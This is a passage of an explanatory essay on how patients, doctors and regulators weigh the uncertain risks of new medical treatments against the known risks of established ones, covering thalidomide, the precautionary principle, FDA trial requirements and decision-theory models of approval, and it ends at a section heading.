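# New versus established medical treatments: how people and regulators weigh unknown risks against known ones

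## Choosing between an established treatment and a new one

Patients, doctors and regulators often have to choose between an established treatment and a new one. An established treatment has been used widely for long enough that doctors have measured its common harms. A new treatment, whether or not a regulator has approved it, has little or no record outside trials. It may work better than the established one or harm fewer people, but there is less evidence about its harms. Economists, doctors and regulators still disagree about how much that should count against it.

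Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, use invented numbers to describe a choice between two contrast agents, substances that make organs easier to see on a CT scan. Old Drug has been on sale for decades and kills 1 patient in 100,000. New Drug works identically and costs the same. The best estimate from its trials is that it kills 1 in 150,000, but some scientists think it never kills anyone and others think it could kill as many as 1 in 50,000. New Drug is therefore a third less deadly than Old Drug on the best estimate, but it could be twice as deadly.

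Viscusi had earlier asked 91 American state judges to imagine that they ran the company and could sell only one of the two drugs. Fifty-seven percent chose Old Drug, usually explaining that a drug with well-known properties carried less risk of liability. Patients don't face liability, so the survey is weak evidence of how they would choose, but the numbers in the scenario illustrate their problem well.

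### Known risks, ambiguous risks and harms nobody has thought of

Old Drug carries a known risk, a chance of harm that researchers have estimated from many cases. New Drug carries an ambiguous risk, which means the size of the risk is itself uncertain because there is little evidence. An ambiguous risk still has an average. For example, someone might believe there are two chances in three that New Drug never kills and one chance in three that it kills 1 patient in 50,000, which averages to 1 in 150,000. For a patient who will have one scan, the chance of dying is then the same as if researchers had firmly established a risk of 1 in 150,000. But next year's evidence could change the ambiguous estimate a lot.

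Averaging works only for harms that someone has listed. In *Ambiguity, learning opportunities and risk-neutral regulation*, Randall separates games of chance, where a player can list every outcome and calculate its probability, from systems that people only partly understand. In such systems, people may know what could happen but not how likely it is, or they may face "unknown unknowns", outcomes that nobody has identified. Randall, an economist who disputes parts of Viscusi and Zeckhauser's argument, warns against treating these harder cases like games of chance. The contrast agents are a fairly simple case, since everyone knows which harm to look for. A drug that acts on the body in an unfamiliar way may cause a harm that no trial was designed to detect.

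### False approval and false rejection

A regulator can approve a new treatment that is useless or does more harm than good (false approval), or block or delay one that would have done more good than harm (false rejection). Wiedemann (2026), writing in a German drug bulletin, describes regulators around the world as facing a tension between these two errors. Requiring more evidence usually makes false approval rarer, but patients then wait longer for the treatments that turn out to be good.

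People harmed by a wrongly approved drug are easier to identify than people harmed by a wrongly rejected one, because records show who took the drug, while the patients who never got it suffer or die from a disease they already had. Viscusi and Zeckhauser point out that if nobody tries a new drug, nobody can know whether staying with the old one led to more deaths. Their example is oxaliplatin, a cancer drug that the United States approved in 2002, after at least 29 other countries had done so. If it helped patients in those countries, some Americans died earlier than they would have without the delay, but nobody can identify which ones.

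In practice, the victims of a false approval can be hard to identify. Rofecoxib (Vioxx), a painkiller, went on sale in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attack and stroke. Many people who never took Vioxx have heart attacks, so a doctor can seldom say which patients the drug harmed. *Testing Treatments* (Evans, Thornton and Chalmers, 2011) reports that the company blamed the users' existing risk factors. Victims are easiest to identify when the harm is otherwise rare or comes soon after the dose. Conversely, a patient who campaigns for an unapproved drug and dies without it can be identified, although nobody can be sure that the drug would have worked.

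Visible harms draw more blame, which officials have reason to avoid. People may also judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting, a tendency psychologists call omission bias.

### How a drug reaches patients

In the United States, a company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a new drug. After laboratory and animal tests, the company runs trials in people. FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, outlines the stages of these trials as follows.

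| Phase | People taking part | Usual length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Dose and immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Side effects and early signs of benefit | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Proof of benefit, and most of the safety data | About 25–30% |
| 4 | Several thousand | After approval | Safety in ordinary use | |

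Multiplying the shares together, about 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. (Many medical devices take a different route, in which the maker shows that the device is similar to one already on sale.)

A pivotal trial is a large trial on which a regulator bases its decision to approve a treatment. For decades the FDA generally wanted two, though Congress made clear in 1997 that one could be enough if other evidence confirmed it. In February 2026, two of the agency's leaders announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the normal requirement. They acknowledge that if a drug does nothing, a single trial will favour it by chance 250 times in 10,000, while two trials will both favour it about 6 times in 10,000 (0.025 × 0.025 ≈ 0.0006). But they argue that scientists'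 understanding of how drugs work can now provide much of the assurance that a second trial used to give.

The agency followed in June with draft guidance on relying on a single trial. Its notice, FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), also defends accepting more uncertainty in some critical settings, given "the risk of rejecting or delaying the marketing of an effective therapy" (false rejection).

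Prasad and Makary's arithmetic covers only benefit. A second trial also adds patients in whom a harm might show up, so dropping it means relying more on doctors and regulators to notice harms after approval. The two officials link the change to a new effort to collect data on drugs already on the market.

### What stays unknown on approval day

FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) recommends that about 1,500 people take a drug before approval if patients will use it for six months or more to treat a condition that is not life-threatening. Of these, 300 to 600 should take it for six months and 100 for a year. FDA often approves drugs for life-threatening diseases after fewer people have taken them. The agency expects some risks to emerge only after tens of thousands or even millions of people have used a drug.

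The rule of three shows how much such numbers can miss. If none of *n* patients suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in *n*. If a drug harms each patient with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* escape harm is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a drug that seriously harms 1 patient in 1,000, the chance that a trial of 3,000 people has no cases is therefore 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. BMJ's *Rare adverse events in clinical trials* (2017) likewise says that researchers must study 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of such a reaction. If a million patients then took the drug, about 1,000 would be seriously harmed.

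The result is an upper limit, and the true rate may well be zero. But after 1,500 patients with no cases, a rate of 1 in 500 remains possible. For a harm that takes a year of use to appear, only the 100 long-term patients count, and the limit rises to about 3 in 100. To rule out a death rate of 1 in 50,000 for the contrast agents, researchers would need 150,000 patients without a death, fifty times as many as in the largest usual phase 3 trial. An estimate as low as 1 in 150,000 would have to depend largely on scientific judgement, because no ordinary trial could measure a death rate that low.

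Actual trials detect harms less reliably than the formula suggests, because it assumes that later patients resemble those in the trial and that someone recognises each case. A single liver failure among 3,000 people can look like chance. When the harm is common, such as a heart attack, researchers have to compare its rate in two groups, and detecting a modest increase takes many more patients. According to the BMJ article, most trials have enough patients to detect benefits but not harms, and researchers report harms selectively or misread them. For example, Evans and colleagues write that the studies Vioxx's maker submitted for approval were generally small and not designed to assess heart attacks and strokes properly, although company scientists already knew that the drug might affect blood clotting.

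### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

People often cite thalidomide in arguments about new drugs. The German company Chemie Grünenthal patented it in 1954 and began selling it as a sedative later in the decade. At the time, doctors commonly prescribed barbiturates, but an overdose could cause a coma. An overdose of thalidomide did not, so doctors who switched believed they were replacing a known danger with something safer. They recommended it especially to pregnant women, who also took it for morning sickness. Routine tests on rodents had found no toxicity, so nobody anticipated that it would harm unborn children, according to *Long-term follow-up of thalidomide embryopathy*, a study of people born with the resulting defects.

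Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States in September 1960, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, who found the evidence inadequate and held to that view under constant pressure from the company. Reports of nerve damage in adults also counted against the drug, according to *Thalidomide-Revisited*, a later review. In the spring of 1961, after those reports, Kelsey asked the company for evidence that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, although nobody had yet linked it to birth defects.

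Late in 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to birth defects in which babies' hands and feet seemed to grow straight from the body. Grünenthal, the manufacturer, withdrew the drug that November. By then it had reached 46 countries. Estimates of the number of affected children exceed 10,000, but the true figure is unknown. WETA counts 17 cases in the United States.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been calling for stricter drug regulation for two years, to little effect. News of Kelsey's refusal won him support, and President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in October 1962. Under the previous law, a company had to submit evidence of safety but could start selling the drug 60 days after filing unless the FDA objected. According to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*, published by the FDA, the amendments ended automatic approval and gave the agency 180 days to evaluate each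 application. They also required companies to show through well-controlled studies that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to report harms promptly once it was on sale.

The new requirement to prove effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Kelsey kept it off the American market under the old law, and American children escaped harm largely because she delayed approval long enough for the danger to come to light in other countries. In 1965 a doctor reported that thalidomide relieved an inflammatory complication of leprosy, and the FDA has since approved it as a cancer treatment. A permanent ban would have been a false rejection for patients with these diseases.

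### Ellsberg's urn

After thalidomide, it is easy to understand why people are wary of treatments with a short record. But people also avoid uncertain odds when only money is at stake. Ambiguity aversion is the preference for a known risk over an ambiguous one of the same expected size. The classic demonstration is a puzzle Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion the player does not know. The player chooses between bets A and B, and then between C and D.

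| Bet | Pays $100 if the ball is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Red | 1/3 |
| B | Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| C | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| D | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Randall reports that most people pick A and D. Picking A over B makes sense for someone who thinks the urn holds fewer than 30 black balls. But then it holds more than 30 yellow ones, and C is a better bet than D. No single belief about the urn makes both A and D the better choice. A and D are alike in that the player knows the odds.

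An established drug is like bet A, and a new one is like bet B. The comparison is imperfect because Ellsberg's players stand to win a prize, whereas patients stand to be hurt, and Viscusi and Zeckhauser note that ambiguity aversion seems weaker for losses. Ellsberg's players also know all the possible outcomes, since every ball is red, black or yellow, but women who took thalidomide in 1960 did not know that it could cause birth defects. The judges who chose Old Drug went further than ambiguity aversion strictly requires, since they accepted a higher expected risk of death in order to know its size. Fear of liability explains some of that, and status quo bias, a preference for keeping things as they are, may explain some more.

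### Four positions

People who accept all of these facts still disagree about what a regulator or a patient should do. Supporters of the precautionary principle, the family of rules that restrict an activity before anyone has proved it harmful, would keep a new treatment from patients until its maker shows that it is safe and that it works. Others would give deaths from false rejection and false approval equal weight, and would approve any treatment whose expected benefits exceed its expected harms. Others would often try the uncertain treatment because of its option value, the extra worth of a choice that people can revise once they see the results. Some would leave the decision to informed patients, because people differ in their risk tolerance, the largest chance of a given harm that they will accept for a given benefit.

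## The case for making new treatments prove themselves

The maker of a new treatment usually knows more about it than anyone else and profits if it sells, but patients bear the harm if it turns out to be dangerous. Supporters of the precautionary principle conclude that the maker should have to supply the evidence, but they disagree about how much to demand and what to do while it is missing.

### Weak and strong versions

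The precautionary principle developed in environmental law. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. In the 1998 Wingspread Statement, a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists went further, calling for precautionary measures against any threat to health or the environment. They put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity that poses the threat.

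In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein borrows four versions of the principle from Richard Stewart, another American legal scholar. The right-hand column shows how each might apply to a drug.

| Version | Rule | Possible use for a drug |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Uncertainty about a harm is no bar to regulating it | Adding a warning before anyone has proved that the drug causes the harm |
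| Margin of safety | Keep exposure below the level at which harm has appeared | Setting the maximum dose well below the lowest harmful one |
| Best available technology | Require the best safeguards unless the promoter shows there is no appreciable risk | Making every patient have regular blood tests |
| Prohibitory | Ban the activity unless the promoter shows there is no appreciable risk | Keeping the drug off the market |

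Nonpreclusion is a weak version because it allows a regulator to act on incomplete evidence but doesn't require it to. The last two are strong because they make restriction the default, and the promoter has to make the case for lifting it. Sachs (2011) defines the strong principle in much the same way in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*. Regulators should presume in favour of restricting a product that poses a serious threat, even if they don't fully understand the threat, and its promoter has to overcome that presumption. Legislators decide how much risk is acceptable.

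### Why the maker should carry the burden

Sachs uses drug approval as a leading example because the FDA keeps a new drug off the market by default. Osimani, Russo and Williamson (2011), in *Scientific Evidence and the Law*, describe the same arrangement in Germany, where lawyers call it a "prohibition with reserve of permission." The FDA can refuse a drug if it finds the company's evidence inadequate, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide, without having to show that the drug is dangerous.

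Approval is more lenient than Stewart's prohibitory version in that a company has to show that a drug's benefits justify its risks, not that the risks are negligible. Regulators approve many cancer drugs even though they are highly toxic.

The main advantage of this arrangement is that it produces evidence. Sachs compares drugs with industrial chemicals, which American law treated in the opposite way when he was writing. Under a 1976 statute, companies could sell most chemicals without routine safety testing, and the government had to prove an unreasonable risk before it could restrict one. Companies had introduced about 84,000 chemicals by 2011. Basic toxicity data existed for only a few thousand of them, and the government had restricted five. A company had little to gain from testing its own chemical, since the results might give the government a reason to restrict it, whereas a drug company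 has to run trials before it can sell its product.

Much of what doctors know about a new drug's harms when it is approved comes from research the law required the company to do. But companies design most of the trials and have little reason to look hard for harms, as the small studies of Vioxx illustrate.

### The risk tax

Even a well-run trial is better at measuring benefits than harms. Fenyves, a primary care doctor in New York, argues that doctors know most of a treatment's benefits from the start but may need years or decades to discover all its risks. He proposes that doctors apply a "risk tax", a deduction for undiscovered harms, especially when the treatment is new.

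In one hypothetical case, a man who had a heart attack a year earlier visits his doctor in April 1988 with a stomach bug that is already clearing up. The doctor prescribes the antibiotic ciprofloxacin because "it can't hurt". Two weeks later the man has sharp pains in the back of his ankles, and the doctor gives him ibuprofen. Two weeks after that he has a second heart attack. Researchers have since linked ciprofloxacin to tendon pain and rupture, and ibuprofen and similar painkillers to heart attacks. The doctor could not have been expected to know about these harms in 1988, but could have noticed that the antibiotic offered almost no benefit to justify the risk of unknown harms.

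Fenyves doesn't quantify the tax, but Viscusi and Zeckhauser's example of two contrast agents shows when its size would matter. On the best estimates, New Drug causes 1 fewer death per 300,000 scans than Old Drug. If a doctor thinks New Drug is likely to have an undiscovered effect that kills more often than that, Old Drug is the better choice. But if a new drug saved 1 patient in 10, no plausible tax would cancel the benefit. The tax therefore counts mainly against treatments that offer a small improvement. Fenyves applies it this way when he criticises American doctors for giving updated Covid boosters to healthy young people, who in his view had little to gain.

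His story also shows that a drug's age is a poor guide to how much remains unknown about it. Ciprofloxacin was new to American doctors in 1988, but ibuprofen had been on sale for well over a decade. He also points out that doctors prescribed antibiotics for more than half a century before most of them considered the effect on the body's beneficial bacteria. Established treatments may have undiscovered harms too, so a fair comparison would allow for unknown harms in both treatments, but more in the new one.

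Some American doctors who share this outlook call themselves medical conservatives. The Lown Institute's *Why you should be a “medical conservative”* summarises an essay by four of them, John Mandrola, Adam Cifu, Vinay Prasad and Andrew Foy. The four would adopt a new treatment only when unbiased, high-quality evidence shows a clear benefit. They note how often better trials have overturned standard practice, such as using stents to open narrowed arteries in people with stable chest pain. Doctors find it hard to give up a treatment once it is routine, which is a reason to ask for evidence first.

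Prasad later became one of the two FDA leaders who made a single pivotal trial the agency's normal requirement. A person can favour both easier approval and cautious prescribing without contradiction, but easier approval leaves doctors to do more of the checking.

### Waiting five or seven years

In 1999 the Health Research Group of Public Citizen, an American consumer group, began advising people not to take a new drug until five years after its approval. Worst Pills, Best Pills' *New Research Results on Safety of Newly Approved Drugs* (2002) announced an increase to seven years, after a study found that about half of all withdrawals and new warnings of the most serious kind came within that time. The group makes an exception for the rare drug with a documented advantage over older ones. According to Formulary Watch, Cassie Frank and her co-authors did their own study of drug safety and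 similarly advised doctors and patients to avoid new drugs unless they were true breakthroughs.

The rule works best for patients who have a good alternative. Cerivastatin (Baycol), a cholesterol drug, came off the market because it could cause life-threatening muscle damage. Five other drugs of the same type were already on sale, and the newsletter considers them safer. A patient who took one of them while waiting to see how cerivastatin turned out gave up very little.

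Seven years is a compromise, since half of the warnings and withdrawals come later. In NPS MedicineWise's *The seven year rule for safer prescribing* (2012), the Health Research Group defends the figure by saying that 15 of the 16 withdrawals in the study had happened by then. But it complains that the FDA is slow to act on evidence of harm. Sibutramine, a diet drug, went on sale in 1997 despite what the group calls clear evidence of a risk to the heart. It stayed on the American market until 2010, so a patient who followed the rule could have started taking it in 2004.

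Waiting can be sensible for one patient, but the rule also has to be unworkable as a policy for all of them, because a drug's harms come to light during those seven years only if some patients take it. If everybody waited, doctors would know little more about the drug in the seventh year than on the day of its approval.

In June 2026, Public Citizen supported the approval of a new mRNA flu vaccine and a requirement for further studies of its safety and effectiveness once it was in use.

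### Stegenga on low confidence

The philosopher Jacob Stegenga gives a broader reason for doubt in his book *Medical Nihilism*. Philosophical Disquisitions (2019), a philosophy blog, sets out his argument using Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is the claim that a treatment works and E is the evidence in its favour. P(H|E), the confidence that someone should have in the treatment after seeing the evidence, will be low if three things are true:

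- P(H) is low. Few treatments work well, so any particular one probably doesn't.
- P(E|H) is low. If the treatment did work well, trials would tend to show larger and more consistent effects than they do.
- P(E) is high. Favourable evidence is likely to turn up whether or not the treatment works, because researchers have so much freedom in how they design and analyse trials.

A hypothetical example shows how much the last condition matters. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 new treatments work, and that 80 of those 100 get favourable trial results. If 2.5% of the 900 useless treatments, about 23 of them, also get favourable results, then 78% of the treatments with favourable results work. If loose methods raise that 2.5% to 30%, 270 useless treatments get favourable results, and the share of treatments with favourable results that work drops to 23%.

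In *The case for medical nihilism and “gentle medicine”*, Smith (2018) reports that Stegenga also thinks medical research consistently underestimates harms. Smith suspects that many doctors already reason in this sceptical way.

Stegenga's argument does little to favour established treatments over new ones. He applied it to novel treatments in a talk advertised by the Centre for Medical Humanities, but it extends to any treatment whose reputation rests on the same kind of trial, including many established ones. It is more useful to someone choosing between a new drug and no drug. Stegenga wants medicine to put less effort into "magic bullets" and more into other ways of improving health.

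### Osimani on suspected harms

Barbara Osimani, a philosopher who works on drug safety, finds a more precise form of precaution in German law. In 1970 the court in the thalidomide case held that drug companies must act on a well-founded suspicion of harm, because patients may be injured while scientists look for proof. The German Medicines Act of 1976 made this a general rule. Previously, the authorities could count a harm against a drug only when they were certain the drug caused it.

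Osimani (2013), in *An Epistemic Analysis of the Precautionary Principle*, interprets the rule as an instruction to count suspected harms as well, each multiplied by the probability that the drug is responsible. In her example, a drug is worth 100 units of health to its users, and living with the untreated disease is worth 70. Doctors then notice a possible side effect. If the drug really causes it, the drug is worth only 60, and patients would be better off without it. If *p* is the probability that the drug causes the side effect, keeping it on the market is worth

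60*p* + 100(1 − *p*).

This is less than 70 when *p* is greater than 3/4, so the regulator should withdraw the drug only if it is more than 75% sure that the drug is to blame.

More generally, if the drug is worth *V* when the suspicion is false and *S* when it is true, and the best alternative is worth *A*, the regulator should withdraw the drug when

*p* > (*V* − *A*) / (*V* − *S*).

If the suspected harm would reduce the drug's worth to 0, the threshold would fall from 75% to 30%. If the harm stayed the same but patients could switch to another drug worth 95, it would fall to 12.5%. A weak suspicion can therefore justify withdrawing a drug that has a good substitute, while a much stronger one may not justify withdrawing the only treatment for a serious disease. Public Citizen's exception for breakthrough drugs rests on a similar idea.

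Osimani denies that this is risk aversion or a reversal of the burden of proof. Under her rule, regulators give a suspected harm no extra weight for being uncertain, but they stop treating it as zero. The rule can still favor a new treatment. In the contrast agent example, if New Drug kills either nobody or 1 patient in 50,000, a regulator should prefer it to Old Drug unless the second possibility is more than 50% likely.

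To use the rule, someone has to estimate *p*. Standard statistical tests don't supply it, because they calculate how surprising the data would be if the drug were harmless, not how likely the drug is to be harmful. Osimani gives the example of a dispute about paracetamol. Many observational studies had linked it to asthma, and in 2011 a children's lung specialist, John McBride, argued that the link was strong enough for doctors to change their prescribing. Other doctors wanted randomised trials first. They had a point, because parents give paracetamol to children with feverish chest infections, and those children may be more likely to develop asthma anyway. Osimani argues that observational studies can still raise the probability of harm without proving it. But Osimani and colleagues acknowledge that German law doesn't specify how probable a harm has to be before the authorities should act.

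The rule also works only if someone already suspects a harm, and nobody suspected birth defects when thalidomide went on sale. Similarly, according to *Managing the Pandemic*, the EU's Court of Justice expects authorities to identify a possible harm to health before they invoke the precautionary principle. The risk tax and the waiting rule are cruder than Osimani's calculation, but they offer some protection against harms that nobody has thought of.

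### Does the strong principle forbid everything?

Sunstein accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle, which he compares to wearing a seat belt. He objects that the strong version forbids every option, including doing nothing. Patients may die from an undiscovered side effect if a regulator approves a drug, or from their disease if it doesn't, so a rule against any step that might cause serious harm forbids both choices. Doctors would face the same problem with antidepressants that might slightly raise the risk of breast cancer, because leaving depression untreated is dangerous too.

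He thinks people overlook this because they feel losses more keenly than missed gains, assume that nature is benign, and look at one hazard at a time. The principle seems to give them clear advice only because they have left out some of the dangers.

Sachs replies that Sunstein attacks an extreme version of the precautionary principle, one that demands regulation of any possible risk even on speculative evidence. The version Sachs defends doesn't require proof that a product is free of risk. Legislators could require the maker to show that the benefits outweigh the harms, which is ordinary cost-benefit analysis with the burden of proof moved to the maker. Regulators can still reach a decision when the evidence is inadequate, because the product has to wait by default. He adds that the FDA has worked this way for decades while the United States built the most innovative and profitable drug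 industry in the world.

This answers the charge of incoherence well, because it is possible to follow a rule about who has to prove what. The success of the drug industry is weaker evidence. Sachs mentions the life-saving antibiotics that companies have developed since the 1940s, but those that went on sale before the 1962 amendments never faced the full burden he defends. And no one can count the useful drugs that companies abandoned because of the cost of proof.

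Sachs's reply also leaves out what happens to patients during the wait. He is mainly concerned with industrial chemicals, and a toy company can usually do without a suspect plastic softener for a few years with little harm to anyone's health. For someone with a fatal disease, the delay may be more dangerous than the drug. *Ethics of Clinical Science in a Public Health Emergency* notes that thalidomide, which led to much of the stricter regulation, was not a treatment for a deadly disease. Sachs accepts that the strong principle shouldn't govern every risk, and that it will sometimes restrict products that turn out to be less dangerous than people feared.

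The conflict is sharpest for treatments whose safety is hardest to study. *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* (2025) recommends precaution for drugs that treat rare diseases and for gene and cell therapies, because so little safety data exists. But many of these patients have no good alternative, which by Osimani's calculation is a reason to tolerate more suspicion of harm. Approving these treatments and monitoring them closely would address both concerns better than refusing approval.

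### Huber on old and new risks

Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, argues that precaution against new products can make life more dangerous. Under American law, he observes, an agency generally has to show that an old product is dangerous before restricting it, but it can keep a new one out merely because nobody has shown that it is safe. This difference might be reasonable if new products added to the risks people already face, but most of them replace something. If the old product is more dangerous, keeping out the new one leads to more deaths.

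Several of Huber's examples come from the FDA's regulation of food and drink. The agency took ten years to approve the sweetener aspartame. The law didn't let it approve aspartame just for being safer than saccharin, which Congress had kept on sale despite some evidence of risk. The FDA also banned a type of plastic bottle that released small amounts of a carcinogen into drinks. It had no authority to consider the danger from exploding glass bottles, which by Huber's account had injured tens of thousands of Americans a year.

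The cost of testing also keeps some safe products off the market. If testing a pesticide costs $20 million and the company expects to make only $19 million from selling it, the company won't apply for approval. Politicians hear few complaints, because the people who would have benefited don't know what they have missed.

Huber exaggerates when he writes that new products are "almost uniformly safer" than the ones they replace. He offers examples but no systematic evidence, and medicine has plenty of counterexamples, including thalidomide. But his proposal doesn't depend on this claim. He wants regulators to compare each new product with whatever people would otherwise use, and to judge both by roughly the same standard.

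Drug regulators already do some of this. Osimani and colleagues write that a new drug in Germany must have benefits that outweigh its risks and must also compare well with treatments already on sale. But regulators seldom withdraw an old drug just because a better one has arrived. Old Drug could stay on the market for years while New Drug's maker tried to prove its case, even though Old Drug probably kills more patients.

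### Which versions survive

Banning a new treatment until its maker proves that it poses no appreciable risk is unjustified, because this ignores the patients harmed by waiting. Weak precaution, the view that regulators can act without certainty, is defensible but settles very little, because almost everyone already accepts it.

The burden of proof should stay with the maker because it produces evidence that companies would otherwise have little reason to collect. To meet Sunstein's and Huber's objections, regulators should demand less proof when the disease is severe or the existing treatments are poor. Waiting several years before taking a new drug is reasonable advice only for a patient who is doing well on an older one.

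Osimani's version is the hardest to fault, but it leaves out much of what people usually mean by precaution. A regulator who followed it would estimate the probable size of every suspected harm and compare the total with the harm of going without the treatment, giving neither extra weight.

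## The case for counting both kinds of error equally

A patient who dies of a drug's side effects has lost no more than one who dies because the drug was unavailable. Many economists conclude that regulators should give equal weight to deaths from false approvals and deaths from false rejections, and approve a treatment if they expect it to save more lives than it takes. Like Osimani, they would count an uncertain harm at its probable size. They would use the same calculation to decide how strong a company's evidence has to be.

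### Survival with and without the drug

Viscusi and Zeckhauser start with a patient who faces one decision and two possible outcomes, life and death. Without the drug, the patient survives with probability *s*. The drug raises that probability by *i*, because it treats the disease, and lowers it by *r*, because it sometimes kills. A patient who takes it therefore survives with probability

*s* + *i* − *r*.

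Anyone who simply wants the best chance of living should take the drug when *i* is greater than *r*. But many people mind being killed by a treatment more than dying of a disease, so the two economists let each death from the drug count *w* times as much as a death it prevents. A patient who thinks this way gives the drug a score of

*s* + *i* − *wr*

and takes it when *i* is greater than *wr*. If *w* is 1.5 and the drug kills 10% of the people who take it, it has to save more than 15% of them to be worth taking (1.5 × 10% = 15%).

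A high *w* leads to more deaths. Suppose a drug saves 14% of patients and kills 10%. Patients with a *w* of 1.5 will refuse it, and for every 1,000 who do, about 40 more will die than if they had all accepted. Viscusi and Zeckhauser set *w* at 1, but whether a higher figure is ever justified is a moral question outside the model's scope.

In the mid-1990s Zeckhauser's wife, Sally, learned that she had stage 3 breast cancer. A bone marrow transplant was one option, but her doctors disliked it because it killed 4% of patients. The couple asked how much it would raise her chance of survival, and the doctors reluctantly guessed 10 percentage points. The net gain was therefore 6 points, which justified the transplant for anyone with a *w* below 2.5. The transplant nearly killed her, but she was healthy when the article appeared in 2015.

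The couple's arithmetic was right, but the 10-point gain was a guess. Randomised trials later did not show that such transplants helped women with breast cancer live longer than standard chemotherapy did. If the true gain was less than 4 points, the transplant made survival less likely. A patient who follows the rule can still pick the more dangerous option when the estimates are poor.

Most treatments also cause harms that are hard to compare with their benefits. Viscusi and Zeckhauser mention tamoxifen and raloxifene, which some women take to avoid breast cancer. Among 1,000 women, the drugs prevent seven to nine invasive breast cancers over five years, but they also cause blood clots in four to seven women and uterine cancer in about four. Simply counting cases would make the drugs look useless or harmful. Someone has to decide how bad a clot is compared with a breast cancer, and women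 may reasonably disagree. Equal counting gives the same harm the same weight whether a drug causes it or prevents it, but it doesn't treat every harm as equally bad.

### Separate pass marks for safety and efficacy

A regulator could instead ask separately whether a drug is safe enough and whether it works well enough. In Viscusi and Zeckhauser's simplified account, the FDA does roughly this, approving a drug only if *r* is below one fixed limit and *i* is above another. The table applies such a rule to three invented drugs for a fatal disease. To pass, a drug must kill no more than 2% of patients and save at least 5%.

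| Drug | Saves | Kills | Net lives saved per 1,000 patients | Result with separate pass marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 1.5% | 45 | Approved |
| B | 20% | 3% | 170 | Rejected as unsafe |
| C | 4% | 0.1% | 39 | Rejected as too weak |

All three drugs save lives on balance, but only A passes, even though B would save almost four times as many people. Even a regulator with a *w* of 1.5 would prefer B. The rule goes wrong because it never compares the two columns, so a large benefit can't make up for a moderate risk.

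Even among patients with the same disease, someone whose illness is advanced may gain far more from a drug than someone in the early stages, and should accept a higher risk to get it. A single limit on *r* can't suit both.

The FDA is less rigid than this. Viscusi and Zeckhauser acknowledge that outsiders can't see exactly how it balances benefits against risks, and that its limits may vary with the seriousness of the disease. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the agency adjusts the risk it will accept to patients' needs, so those with no options left can get drugs that others might consider too dangerous. The article describes these adjustments as seemingly case by case, which makes them hard to defend. A fixed ratio of lives saved to lives lost would make them easier to check.

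Requiring a minimum benefit has some merit, however. Drug C's advantage is small enough that an undiscovered side effect could cancel it, and Fenyves's risk tax is meant to account for that danger. The tax would take the same few points off Drug B, but Drug B would still be far ahead.

### Stacking one worst case on another

A regulator can also reject good drugs by being cautious about each number separately. Suppose trials suggest that a drug saves 10% of patients and kills 3%, a net gain of 7 percentage points. The standard error, a common measure of how far off an estimate is likely to be, is 3 points for the benefit and 1 point for the harm.

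A cautious regulator might subtract two standard errors from the benefit and add two to the harm. The drug then appears to save 4% and kill 5%, so the regulator rejects it. But the benefit is very unlikely to be that low while the harm is that high. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the net gain is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2 points. Subtracting two of these from the estimated net gain of 7 points leaves a gain of about 0.7 points. A regulator who applied the same margin of safety once, to the net gain, would approve the drug.

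Viscusi and Zeckhauser cite research on the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which sometimes multiplied together high estimates of several factors. Each estimate was at the 95th percentile, meaning the true figure had only a 5% chance of being higher, but the product was beyond the 99th percentile. They admit there is little evidence on how far the FDA does the same with drugs.

The fullest account of the problem is *The Perils of Prudence*, a 1986 article by Nichols and Zeckhauser, mainly about cancer risks from chemicals. They calculate that if a risk is the product of five factors and an agency doubles each one to be safe, its estimate will be 32 times too high (2⁵). Officials who see only the final figure may not realise how much caution has gone into it.

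Worst-case estimates exaggerate risks most where the evidence is thinnest, so they can make the safer option look more dangerous. In Nichols and Zeckhauser's example, one substance is actually twice as dangerous as another. If an agency overestimates the first risk by a factor of 2 and the second by a factor of 10, it will restrict the safer substance more strictly. Exaggerating every risk equally might do little harm, because the safer option would still look safer.

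New treatments are at the same disadvantage. In the contrast agent example, the worst case is about 1 death in 100,000 for Old Drug and 1 in 50,000 for New Drug. A regulator who compared these worst cases would choose Old Drug, although it probably kills more people.

Nichols and Zeckhauser recommend using the average of the possible risks, weighted by how likely each one is. If scientists are 90% sure that a chemical causes cancer in 1 person in 100,000 and think there is a 10% chance that the figure is 1 in 10,000, the average is about 2 in 100,000. That is almost twice the most likely figure but only a fifth of the worst case. If people dread one kind of death more than another, officials should openly give that kind of death more weight in the decision (*w* in the survival model) rather than inflate the estimate of its risk (*r*).

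### How Bayesian decision analysis sets a threshold

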